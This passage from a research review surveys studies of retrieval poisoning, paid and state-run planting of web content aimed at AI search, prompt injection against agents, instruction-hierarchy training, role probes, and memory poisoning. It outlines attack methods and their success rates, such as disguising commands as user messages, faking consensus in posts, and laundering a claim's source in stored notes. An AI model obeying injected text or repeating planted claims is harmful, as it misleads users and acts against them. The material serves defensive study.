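The researchers trained the model only on examples involving newspapers and private people, then tested it on governments and social media. They also added a prompt about credibility. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

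These were exact copies, which ordinary software could have deleted. It is unclear whether the training would help with the same false story in 13 different wordings. The training also made the two ways of adding a second user more similar in effect, which is welcome, but a model that learns to ignore repetition too thoroughly might stop giving weight to independent confirmation. All the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Their ranking of sources also doesn't suit every question, since a government agency is a good source on a birth date but often a poor one on its own country's war.

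### Style, and passages side by side

The style of a false passage also affects how much it misleads a model, and the most misleading style depends on the question. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces MisBench, a test with over ten million false passages about facts from the database Wikidata. Each false claim is written in six styles. Passages in the style of an encyclopedia or a scientific reference misled models more on questions about a single fact, while news reports and confident prose misled them more on questions that combined several facts.

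The researchers also asked models whether a passage was misinformation. Models were better at recognizing it when they knew the relevant fact. One type of passage made a false claim seem plausible by giving a familiar name a new identity. Qwen2.5 72B recognized 57% of these passages as misinformation when it knew the fact and 36% when it didn't. GPT-4o recognized 94% and 89%.

These scores measure only the share of false passages a model flagged, so a model that flagged everything would get 100%. A tendency to flag too much may explain why the smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion weights, caught more plain factual errors than the one with 72 billion. Scores reached 99% on passages about supposed changes over time, but the researchers had given those passages future dates, which may have made them easier to catch. An attacker describing a false update would presumably choose a past date.

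When a model saw only a false passage, its memorization ratio (stored answers as a share of all stored and planted answers) stayed below 20%, even on facts it knew. When it also saw a correct passage, it usually favoured the correct one, and larger models did so more often. Peng and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing passages than at judging one alone. Another possible explanation, as with Xie and colleagues' paired passages, is that the two passages cancel out and leave the model with its stored answer.

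### Planted text in real search products

Laboratory tests put the planted text in a fixed collection. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put theirs on the open web. They invented a product and a concept with no earlier trace online, and took a position on an established topic. In April 2026 they published articles about each on public sites already cited often by ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and several Chinese services. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers.

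Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited an article about the invented concept. A citation shows that the search fetched the article, and a distinctive detail in the answer shows that the model used it. The study therefore separately measures something close to each of the two conditions. The table covers answers from the day a service first cited an article on the subject.

| Subject of the articles | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated planted details |
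|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an established topic | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The rates for the full week are much lower. Across all three subjects, 17.5% of the answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated its details. Perplexity cited articles about the invented concept in 37% of its answers after the first citation but never repeated their details.

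Existing discussion of a topic seems to weaken the effect of planted text. The invented product is a less obvious example, because nobody else had written about it either. But the questions were about comparisons and recommendations, where it had to compete with real products.

Where an article appeared also mattered. One article on a site that a service already favoured had more effect than 20 similar posts elsewhere, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. Germain's hot dog hoax succeeded from his own website, but hardly anyone had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search data for it is a flat line. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, still didn't repeat the story.

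Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within an hour one AI search service cited a post and repeated its details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

States have tried this on a larger scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports on Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, aiming to influence chatbots more than human readers. Publishing in such volume is a sensible strategy, given how repetition affects open models.

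Six chatbots corrected foreign propaganda about three quarters of the time in a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 recent falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by their allies. They asked each chatbot two questions about each falsehood, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed to correct the falsehood in most cases.

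Thirty questions is a small sample, and Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The falsehoods also concerned events that journalists had covered and NewsGuard had checked, so the search could retrieve accurate sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

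Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the company Podqi tested chatbots with shopping questions covering about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky shop in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended the shop and only 9% warned the customer against it. The problem was worst for small brands, which presumably have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

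### Where the defences fail

Filtering out planted texts before the model reads them is difficult. Zou and colleagues reworded the question so that the planted text would resemble it less, but this lowered the rate of false answers only from 97% to 87%. GPT-4 had written the planted passages, so they were fluent and each was worded differently. As a result, looking for text that is hard to predict didn't work, and deleting duplicates made no difference.

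Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences, most of which act after the search has fetched the planted passage. The table shows how often the false answer still appeared after a passage that disputed the correct answer, averaged over the three question sets.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74% | 69% |
| Reword the question before searching | 81% | 61% | 60% |
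| Tell the model to be sceptical | 87% | 20% | 22% |
| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| Combine the passages with stored knowledge | 79% | 64% | 8% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 24% | 14% | 20% |

The table counts only false answers, so a system that ignored every document would score very well, but it would also miss every true correction. The same trade-off applies when users object.

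Voting across passages worked most consistently. The model answers from each group of passages separately, so one planted passage can't influence its answers from the other groups. Suppose the software fetches five passages and the model reads them one at a time. If three contain the right answer, one is planted and one is irrelevant, the right answer wins three votes to one. If the topic is so obscure that the other four are all irrelevant, the planted answer wins one vote to none. Voting also fails when the attacker plants most of the fetched passages, as in the original PoisonedRAG test, or when one planted story has spread to several sites. To hold a vote among sources, the software would need to establish which of them are independent.

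Peng and colleagues suggest having the model look up the subject in Wikipedia, write its own passage from what it finds, and then decide which passage is false. With this method, Llama 3 8B caught 71% of plain factual errors, up from 18%. But the scores aren't fully comparable, because the model was now choosing between two texts, one of which was false by design. Several scores fell for Qwen2.5 14B, which was already good at the task. The method also needs a sound Wikipedia article about the subject, which a new company or a minor official may not have.

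Checking passages against stored knowledge gives the least consistent results. It cut GPT-5.2's false answers to 8% but left GPT-5-mini's at 64%, perhaps because the smaller model had less stored knowledge or relied on it less. It can't help with an invented concept, because the model has nothing stored about it, and it is weak against a passage that claims to update a known fact.

Under the odds calculation, a model should weigh its sources, and the models that Schuster and colleagues tested had sensible preferences to build on. But an attacker can write a government agency's name at the top of a page, and a well-known site is no guarantee either, because its reputation doesn't make each author on it reliable. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on between 8 and 19 of the 20 sites that each AI search service cited most. For a recent event, the official source may also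 be the one spreading the falsehood.

As a last resort, a model can decline to answer, but models often answer even when they have a real reason to doubt. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, although the prompt contained two contradictory tables and no sources or other basis for choosing between them.

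According to NewsGuard figures reported by The Decoder, ten commercial chatbots stopped refusing questions about false claims in the news between August 2024 and August 2025. Refusals fell from 31% to zero, while answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35% and correct rebuttals rose from 51% to 65%. In 2024, the chatbots repeated the claim in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%. At that rate, answering every question would have raised the total from 18% to 26%, so the end of refusals by itself explains only about half of the increase. The rest may come from the web pages the chatbots had started to search, or from the refused questions having been harder. A return to refusing would partly undo the rise in correct rebuttals.

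A model also needs a cue to abstain. Two contradictory passages can provide one, but a lone planted page about an unfamiliar subject contradicts nothing. The model can then probably help most by telling the reader where the claim comes from. In NPR's test, ChatGPT did this when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts. Meta AI did less well with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

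## Commands hidden in a web page

A model that has stored the capital of Poland has some protection against a web page that gives the wrong one, but much less against a page that contains the sentence "Forward the latest email to Mark". Nothing in the model's weights contradicts this sentence, which would be an ordinary request if the user had typed it. An agent has to keep track of where the instruction came from to know that it shouldn't obey.

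Stored knowledge helps against familiar attacks, because a model can learn in training that a request on a web page for a file of passwords is probably an attack. But the owner of such a file may have a good reason to send it somewhere, and an attacker can ask for something that looks harmless. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the content of a request doesn't reveal whether it is an attack. They drew the user's task and the attacker's task at random from the same pool of errands, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. They then put the attacker's task in a tool's output and made it look like a message from the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's task in 72.5% of trials, and every other model tested did so in more than 95%.

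### Ranking instructions by source

Model developers mainly respond by training models to rank instructions by source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed this method. It ranks the application developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and third-party text, such as web pages and tool results, last. OpenAI later added a separate level for application developers, between the system message and the user.

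The training examples teach the model to follow lower-level instructions that fit the higher-level ones, and usually to answer as if it had never seen those that conflict. For the first case, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In an example of the second, the system message asks for a translation into Spanish, and the text to translate is a command to output a certain line of code. The model without this training output the code, while the trained model translated the command.

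Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later paper from OpenAI, state the rule exactly. Let B be the set of replies that the instructions so far allow, and C the set that the next instruction down allows. Then

new B = B ∩ C if the two sets share any replies, and new B = B if they don't

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The model can answer in Spanish without revealing the PIN, so it should follow the user's instruction. Following the web page's instruction would violate the system message, so the model should ignore it.

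Taken literally, this rule would also let a web page add any command that no higher-priority source had ruled out, such as one to forward an email. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. That is safer, but too strict when a user wants an agent to follow the installation steps on a page.

A test of such training should include harmless requests as well as attacks, just as a test of sycophancy should include users who are right. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate at which it resisted attacks rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data. The model still followed most harmless requests about as well as before, but it did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks.

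These scores don't show whether a model obeys an instruction because of its source. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in plain prose or in a data format. Each model followed either kind of instruction more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system message and the user disagreed, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of cases. The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to isolate the effect of the role. Moving one instruction to the system message made three models follow it more often, but made three others, including Llama 3.1 8B, follow it less often.

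*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models, keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and varying how it reached them. When one message contained two conflicting instructions, the models chose the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. On tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, a developer's policy had less influence in the genuine system role than in a user message with a written label. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points and appeared in every model, whether or not it reasoned before answering. By a keyword count, fewer than 3% of the replies to paired instructions mentioned the conflict.

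### Who the model takes to be speaking

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have misidentified where the instruction came from, or may have identified the source correctly and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by training classifiers, which they call role probes, to read from a model's internal state the role it assigns to each word.

Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe because user messages carry user tags but also tend to contain questions, requests and thanks. A probe could score well by detecting questions without measuring the tag's effect. So the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one in turn inside five different tags, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool. Since the same passage appeared under every tag, its wording couldn't help the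 probe tell the tags apart. The researchers also excluded the internal states of the tags themselves, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the model's representation of the words inside it.

The researchers then applied the probes to a real conversation about growing tomatoes. The user's words received an average probability of 74% of being user text, and 75% after the researchers deleted all the tags. The probes still responded to style even though they had learned nothing about it, so the model's internal state must represent tags and style in overlapping ways.

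To see which was stronger when the two conflicted, the researchers placed the whole text of 200 conversations inside tool tags and measured how the model represented the parts a user had written.

| Model | Read as user text, with user tags | Read as user text, with tool tags | Read as tool output, with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
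| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

These models mostly went by how the text sounded. If they had relied on the tags, they would have scored near 0% in the third column and near 100% in the fourth.

Finally, the researchers tested whether this confusion predicts when a model will follow a hidden command. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. The researchers kept the command's wording the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings. Some attributed it to the user, some to a tool, and some to nobody. Before the agent replied, the probe measured how far the model represented the command as user text. The researchers sorted 1,000 attempts into groups by this score. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70%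 in the highest.

A rise of 10 points in the probe's score multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8, even after the researchers controlled for the attributed source. The link therefore doesn't seem to be fully explained by framings that name the user being better attacks regardless of what the model perceives. It is still a correlation, since a framing can affect obedience in ways the probe doesn't measure. Disguising an injection as the model's own reasoning is also effective, and it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attacks on agents that mostly resisted ordinary injections.

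Position also affected perceived role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the context registered as system text, while a properly tagged system message starting at the 100th token scored only 5%. This may help explain why order mattered so much in the tests by Laddha and colleagues, though they measured replies, not internal states.

### A label that is there but doesn't settle the matter

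Although the context labeled the text's source, these models still seemed to infer the source from the qualities of the text, as people do with their memories. Text that imitated another source's style was enough to mislead them.

Sources that differ more should be easier for a model to tell apart, and there is a little evidence for this. According to *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two conflicting instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 points.

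Models also misidentify the source when asked about it directly. Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent each part of a tool result. The models gave the wrong answer for the injected parts that had fooled them, and only for those. Asking about the source had helped Lindsay and Johnson's witnesses, but these models had apparently misjudged the source itself.

Style isn't the only cue, however. Edelman and colleagues took real conversations, merged several messages into one, and asked models whether a passage in it had come from a tool. They also tested random web text, which doesn't sound like any particular speaker, with imitations of the formatting that separates messages. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by the content but failed on the imitation formatting, while GPT-5.4 was misled by content more often than by formatting. Current systems therefore combine several cues, in different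 proportions, rather than going by style alone.

Models do not ignore the real tags either. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that in three of four families of open models, real role tags carried much more authority than ordinary text with the same spelling. Ye and colleagues used linear probes, which detect only information that lies along a straight direction in a model's internal state, so they could have missed information about the tags held in some other form. They also probed only four open models of 20 to 120 billion weights and ran all 1,000 agent attempts on the smallest.

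### Recognising an attack and obeying it anyway

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), supports the other explanation, that models often detect the attack but fail to act on it. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected command. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked turn scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across eight open models, including one with 2.8 trillion weights, the probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and instructions that were all absent from the probes' training data.

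The researchers also read Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 634 attacked turns the probe had flagged. In 47.0% of them, the reasoning identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk.

A model might detect that something is suspicious and still treat an injected command as the user's. But in another test, models chose between pairs of statements about their situation. One statement said that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. Qwen3-8B's preference for that statement separated attacked turns from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.947. A model that can make this distinction has most of what it needs to disobey the injected command.

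*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared several internal signals on the same 2,000 attacks per model, split by whether the attack worked. The table gives the AUROC of four signals for distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

| What the signal measures | Qwen3.6, attack worked | Qwen3.6, attack failed | Gemma 4, attack worked | Gemma 4, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
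| Presence of an injected command | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Exposure to an attack, as defined by Dong and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Resemblance to system text (a role probe) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role probe separated successful attacks more clearly than failed ones, as role confusion predicts. The signal for an injected command separated failed attacks more clearly, perhaps because a model that represents a command as foreign is more likely to resist it. But successful attacks may also look less like typical injections, which would make them harder to detect however the model represents them. The exposure signal was stronger when attacks worked, as expected if models sometimes represent an attack as an attack and still comply.

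Both failures therefore seem to occur. The better explanation is that the model mistakes the command for a user's message when the command closely imitates one, and that it fails to act on a risk it has recognized when it writes down the risk and then follows the command anyway. An experiment that changed the perceived role inside the network, without changing the page, would show more directly how much that role affects whether the model follows the command.

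Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed internal states in this way in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, though they did not specifically change perceived role. When a model was obeying an attack, they replaced its state at one layer with the average state from runs in which it had resisted. In five models, this had little effect in at least the first third of the layers, but at the best later layer it reversed the outcome in 77% to 92% of cases. In the model they examined most closely, an attack was detectable from the first layer. But the attacks in the main experiments came from the user. For commands inside retrieved documents, the replacement worked no better than random numbers of the same size, so the result may not extend to web pages.

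### How often current models obey

A low success rate for injections can mean that a model distinguishes sources well, or only that it would refuse the same requests from a user. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often each model carried out a malicious request directly from the user, then repeated the request inside a tool result made to look like a user's message. They used one group of tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that researchers often use to test injections.

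| Model | Obeyed when the user asked | Obeyed when a tool result asked | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 was the least likely of the six models to carry out a malicious task, but it was just as likely to do so when the task came from a tool result as when it came from the user. A developer looking only at the third column would rank it second best. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two sources better, though far from completely.

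These figures probably overstate the risk in a finished product. The researchers let the attacker insert any text and didn't filter it, but a company can remove suspicious formatting before the model reads it. They also note that Anthropic uses probes to flag injected instructions for Opus 5, a safeguard their measurements didn't include.

Other attacks succeed much less often. Across the tests by Dong and colleagues, attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and 13.6% of the time against five other open models. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attack, and a near-zero rate for a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

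### Training the model to keep to the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues improved on the 2024 training by using an attacking model that wrote a conflicting message, tested whether the model in training followed it, and used the result to revise it. Short programs checked the replies, so the trained model couldn't earn a reward by persuading a lenient judge. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure.

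After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Nearly 12% of those attacks still worked, which is a lot for an agent that an attacker can target repeatedly. The side effects were small. Its scores on science and mathematics questions didn't fall, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat dropped from 71% to 66%.

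A model can also learn to resist one disguise and remain vulnerable to another. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content, and it learned to resist new examples, but its accuracy on imitation formatting never exceeded 36.2%. Training against imitation formatting gave no protection against misleading content. In a tiny network built to study the same question, training against misleading content made the network rely more on formatting but did not teach it to distinguish real formatting from imitations.

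Ye and colleagues would call this memorising attacks. They point out that it also harms the user, because a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse the user's own requests.

### Marking the source inside the model

A second approach makes it easier for the model to identify the source of each word. Normally the words after a role tag look the same to the model whoever wrote them. Some researchers add to every token a fixed pattern of numbers for its role, so every word on a web page carries a mark that the page's author can't change. Others put each role's text in a separate, parallel stream. Edelman and colleagues review this work and write that the designs increased resistance to injections, but that nobody had tested them against imitation formatting.

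The case for such changes is partly theoretical. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data the same way and has no enforced separation between them. The proof doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. Marking every token doesn't guarantee prevention either, since the model must still learn to act on the marks.

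Developers can also monitor the model's internal state without changing the model. The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm if a probe classifies part of that text as a user's message. Edelman and colleagues trained such a probe on conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks. It separated clean tool results from disguised commands almost perfectly, and did better than probes trained on realistic injections. However, the probe can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone.

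When Dong and colleagues' probe detected an attack, their software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult tasks, this cut successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%, and on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero. Inserting the warning on every turn worked about as well against attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-8B completed from 65.6% to 54.3%. When the warning was inserted only after the probe detected an attack, the share was 69.1%. The large drop in successful attacks is further evidence that these models had often detected the attack but failed to use that information.

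Probes can learn the wrong thing, though. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe for Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of harmless texts that resembled attacks. Adding clean conversations, plainly worded attacks and harmless look-alikes to the probe's training data reduced that rate to 6%.

### Limiting what a page can cause

The remaining approach assumes that some injections will fool the model. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes the aim as containing the consequences of an injection, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests having software outside the model decide which text may authorise an action. For instance, the software could use the user's request to list the permitted actions before the agent opens any page. If the user asked for a summary, the list would not include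 sending files, so a hidden command to send one would fail even if the model followed it.

This protection doesn't depend on the model's perception of roles, but it makes an agent less flexible. *DefenseComposer* (2026) compares 66 arrangements of protective software around the same agent. Without any defence, 13.3% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 80.0% of its tasks when not under attack. One stricter defence reduced the attack success rate to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 52.5% of its tasks.

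Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because many useful tasks let outside text influence an action. In one task that Edelman and colleagues wrote, the agent has to read the latest email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email names a time and place. The sender then decides whether the agent adds a meeting and what time it is set for. An agent with permission to pay refunds may have to take the account number from a document. Software can stop text in the document from triggering a different kind of action, but the agent still needs some other way to check the account number.

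## An agent whose notes have lost their source

An agent that reads an account number in an email may not need it until weeks later, when the email is no longer in its context and the number remains only in its notes. If the notes don't record that the number came from an email, neither the model nor the software around it can tell that someone should check the number.

### From a remark to a stored fact

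Agents keep notes in two main ways. When a session grows too long for the context, software replaces the older part with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Developers call this compaction. Many agents also have a long-term memory. A model saves statements that seem worth keeping, and in later sessions the software adds the relevant ones to the context.

Both methods rewrite text, which can remove its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) describes a user who complains about a broken coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". The memory product mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The note omits the speaker and the casual setting, and the added date makes it look like an entry in a staff file. In Kwon's tests, an agent with such a note in its context let Alice open administrator-only files,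 although she had only viewer rights.

Even a perfect reasoner would struggle to weigh a note without a source. Suppose half of an agent's notes about who is an administrator come from a staff directory that is right 99% of the time, and half from gossip that is right half the time. The likelihood ratio of a note from an unknown source is then

(0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.745 / 0.255 ≈ 2.9

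If the agent knew the source, the ratio would be 99 for the directory and 1 for gossip. Without it, the agent has to use 2.9 for both, so it gives the directory far too little weight and gossip too much.

The problem predates today's agents. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied BlenderBot 2, a Facebook chatbot designed to remember personal details about its users. The chatbot saved a memory after only 5% of statements from a collection of Covid rumours and news. When the researchers put a remark about a favourite ice cream before each statement, the rate rose to 93%. In a further test with 150 combinations of a personal remark and a false claim, the chatbot saved the false claim in 114 cases. It was then more than four times as likely to state the claim as fact when someone asked about the subject.

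Rewriting can also replace the true source with a more trusted one. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever the agent sets up monitoring. The agent's memory stores this as the user's own workflow, so the instruction later seems to have the user's authority. In tests based on the simulated workplace AgentDojo, at least 96% of the notes presented outside text as part of the user's history. The models that wrote these notes were small and had no instructions to keep track of sources.

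### Flat claims and hedged ones

Kwon planted remarks about Alice in mem0, in a similar product called LangMem, and in a plain store that keeps every message word for word. Mem0 and LangMem rewrote every remark as an unqualified fact, and the plain store rewrote none.

This contrast is less informative than it looks. The scoring program counted a note as a flat fact if it contained no sign of a speaker, such as "said" or "noted". The plain store puts "user:" before each message, so it was bound to score zero. Also, most of the remarks were casual, like "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and expressed no doubt that a summary could remove.

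In a smaller test that used real hedges about 12 people, another memory product, Zep, removed some expressions of doubt but not others. It never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" claims in 11 of 12 cases.

Kwon tested whether the wording matters by putting different versions of the false note directly into the prompts of five models. The table shows how often each model granted Alice access she shouldn't have had.

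| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| "System of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
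| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because any model that always acts on the note has that rate on the mix of requests Kwon chose. Kwon also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. The percentages therefore describe these constructed scenarios exactly but don't estimate how often such errors happen elsewhere. The differences between wordings are more informative, and they remained when Kwon repeated part of the test at a higher temperature.

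The models responded to how certain the note sounded and hardly at all to who had supplied the claim. In the tests on contradictory tables, naming a government agency or a social media user did change the models' answers, but those models had two claims to compare, while Kwon's had only a single note.

"Reportedly" is an odd exception among the hedges. When GPT-4o mini and Llama explained their decisions, they treated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually wrote that nobody had verified the claim, then granted access anyway. More capable models may do better, since GPT-5.4 granted access in only 5% of cases across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly".

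### Warnings and second records

Labelling the note "unverified" helped only partly. With notes from mem0, it cut wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An explicit instruction not to trust the note stopped wrong grants, but it didn't help the models tell a good note from a bad one. When Kwon gave them a correct note with the same instruction, all five referred every request to a human, including those the note would have settled.

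Storing the original words did not solve the problem either. Without a label, four of the five models granted just as many requests from the plain store as from mem0's notes, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to how casual the remark was.

Adding a second source worked. When three of the models could also see a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, they decided every request correctly and referred none, even without a warning about the note. However, the directory was always right by design, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date or an attacker has altered it.

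Kwon also told the model that writes the notes to preserve any doubt the speaker had expressed. For hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised referrals from 35% to 70%. Notes on confident statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them correctly. The instruction helps when honest users express doubt, but an attacker can still state a lie confidently.

Notes can also mislead without an attacker, because facts change. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had been promoted but later lost her rights. If the conversation mentioned the change, both memory products recorded it and the agent never wrongly granted a request. If the change happened elsewhere, the old note remained, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The agent needed to know how old the information was and to check whether it still held. Knowing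 who had mentioned the promotion wouldn't have helped, since that person had been right at the time.

### Posts read in the background

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that checks email, news feeds and other sources at regular intervals. These background checks, called heartbeats, run in the same session as the user's conversation. Anything the agent reads during a heartbeat can therefore still be in its context when the user asks a question, even though the user never saw it.

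In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a private copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, and planted nine false posts on it. Some recommended software versions with known security flaws, some promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and some cited papers that don't exist. The posts gave the agents no commands, so they were misinformation rather than prompt injection. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts.

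When the agents gave answers later in the same session, the posts misled them in up to 61% of cases. The rate was highest for the "bold" personality when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. It averaged 47% across the five personalities and was 17% for the "skeptical" one. Access to web search lowered the average only to 44%.

Apparent consensus mattered more than the author's rank. The effect shrank sharply when at least one comment expressed doubt, but posts from ordinary accounts remained fairly persuasive if all the comments agreed. One attacker can write all the comments from different accounts, so their agreement may add no evidence. Models made a similar mistake when they gave extra weight to copies of the same passage.

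The claim could reach a new session only if the agent saved it. The researchers varied how the user asked the agent to save it and tested the agents again after a reset. In one version the agent went straight to the false post, and in the other it browsed 20 posts, one of which was false. The table shows results without web search.

| User's request | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, 1 in 20 | Misled later, 1 in 20 |
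|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Save what you've learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

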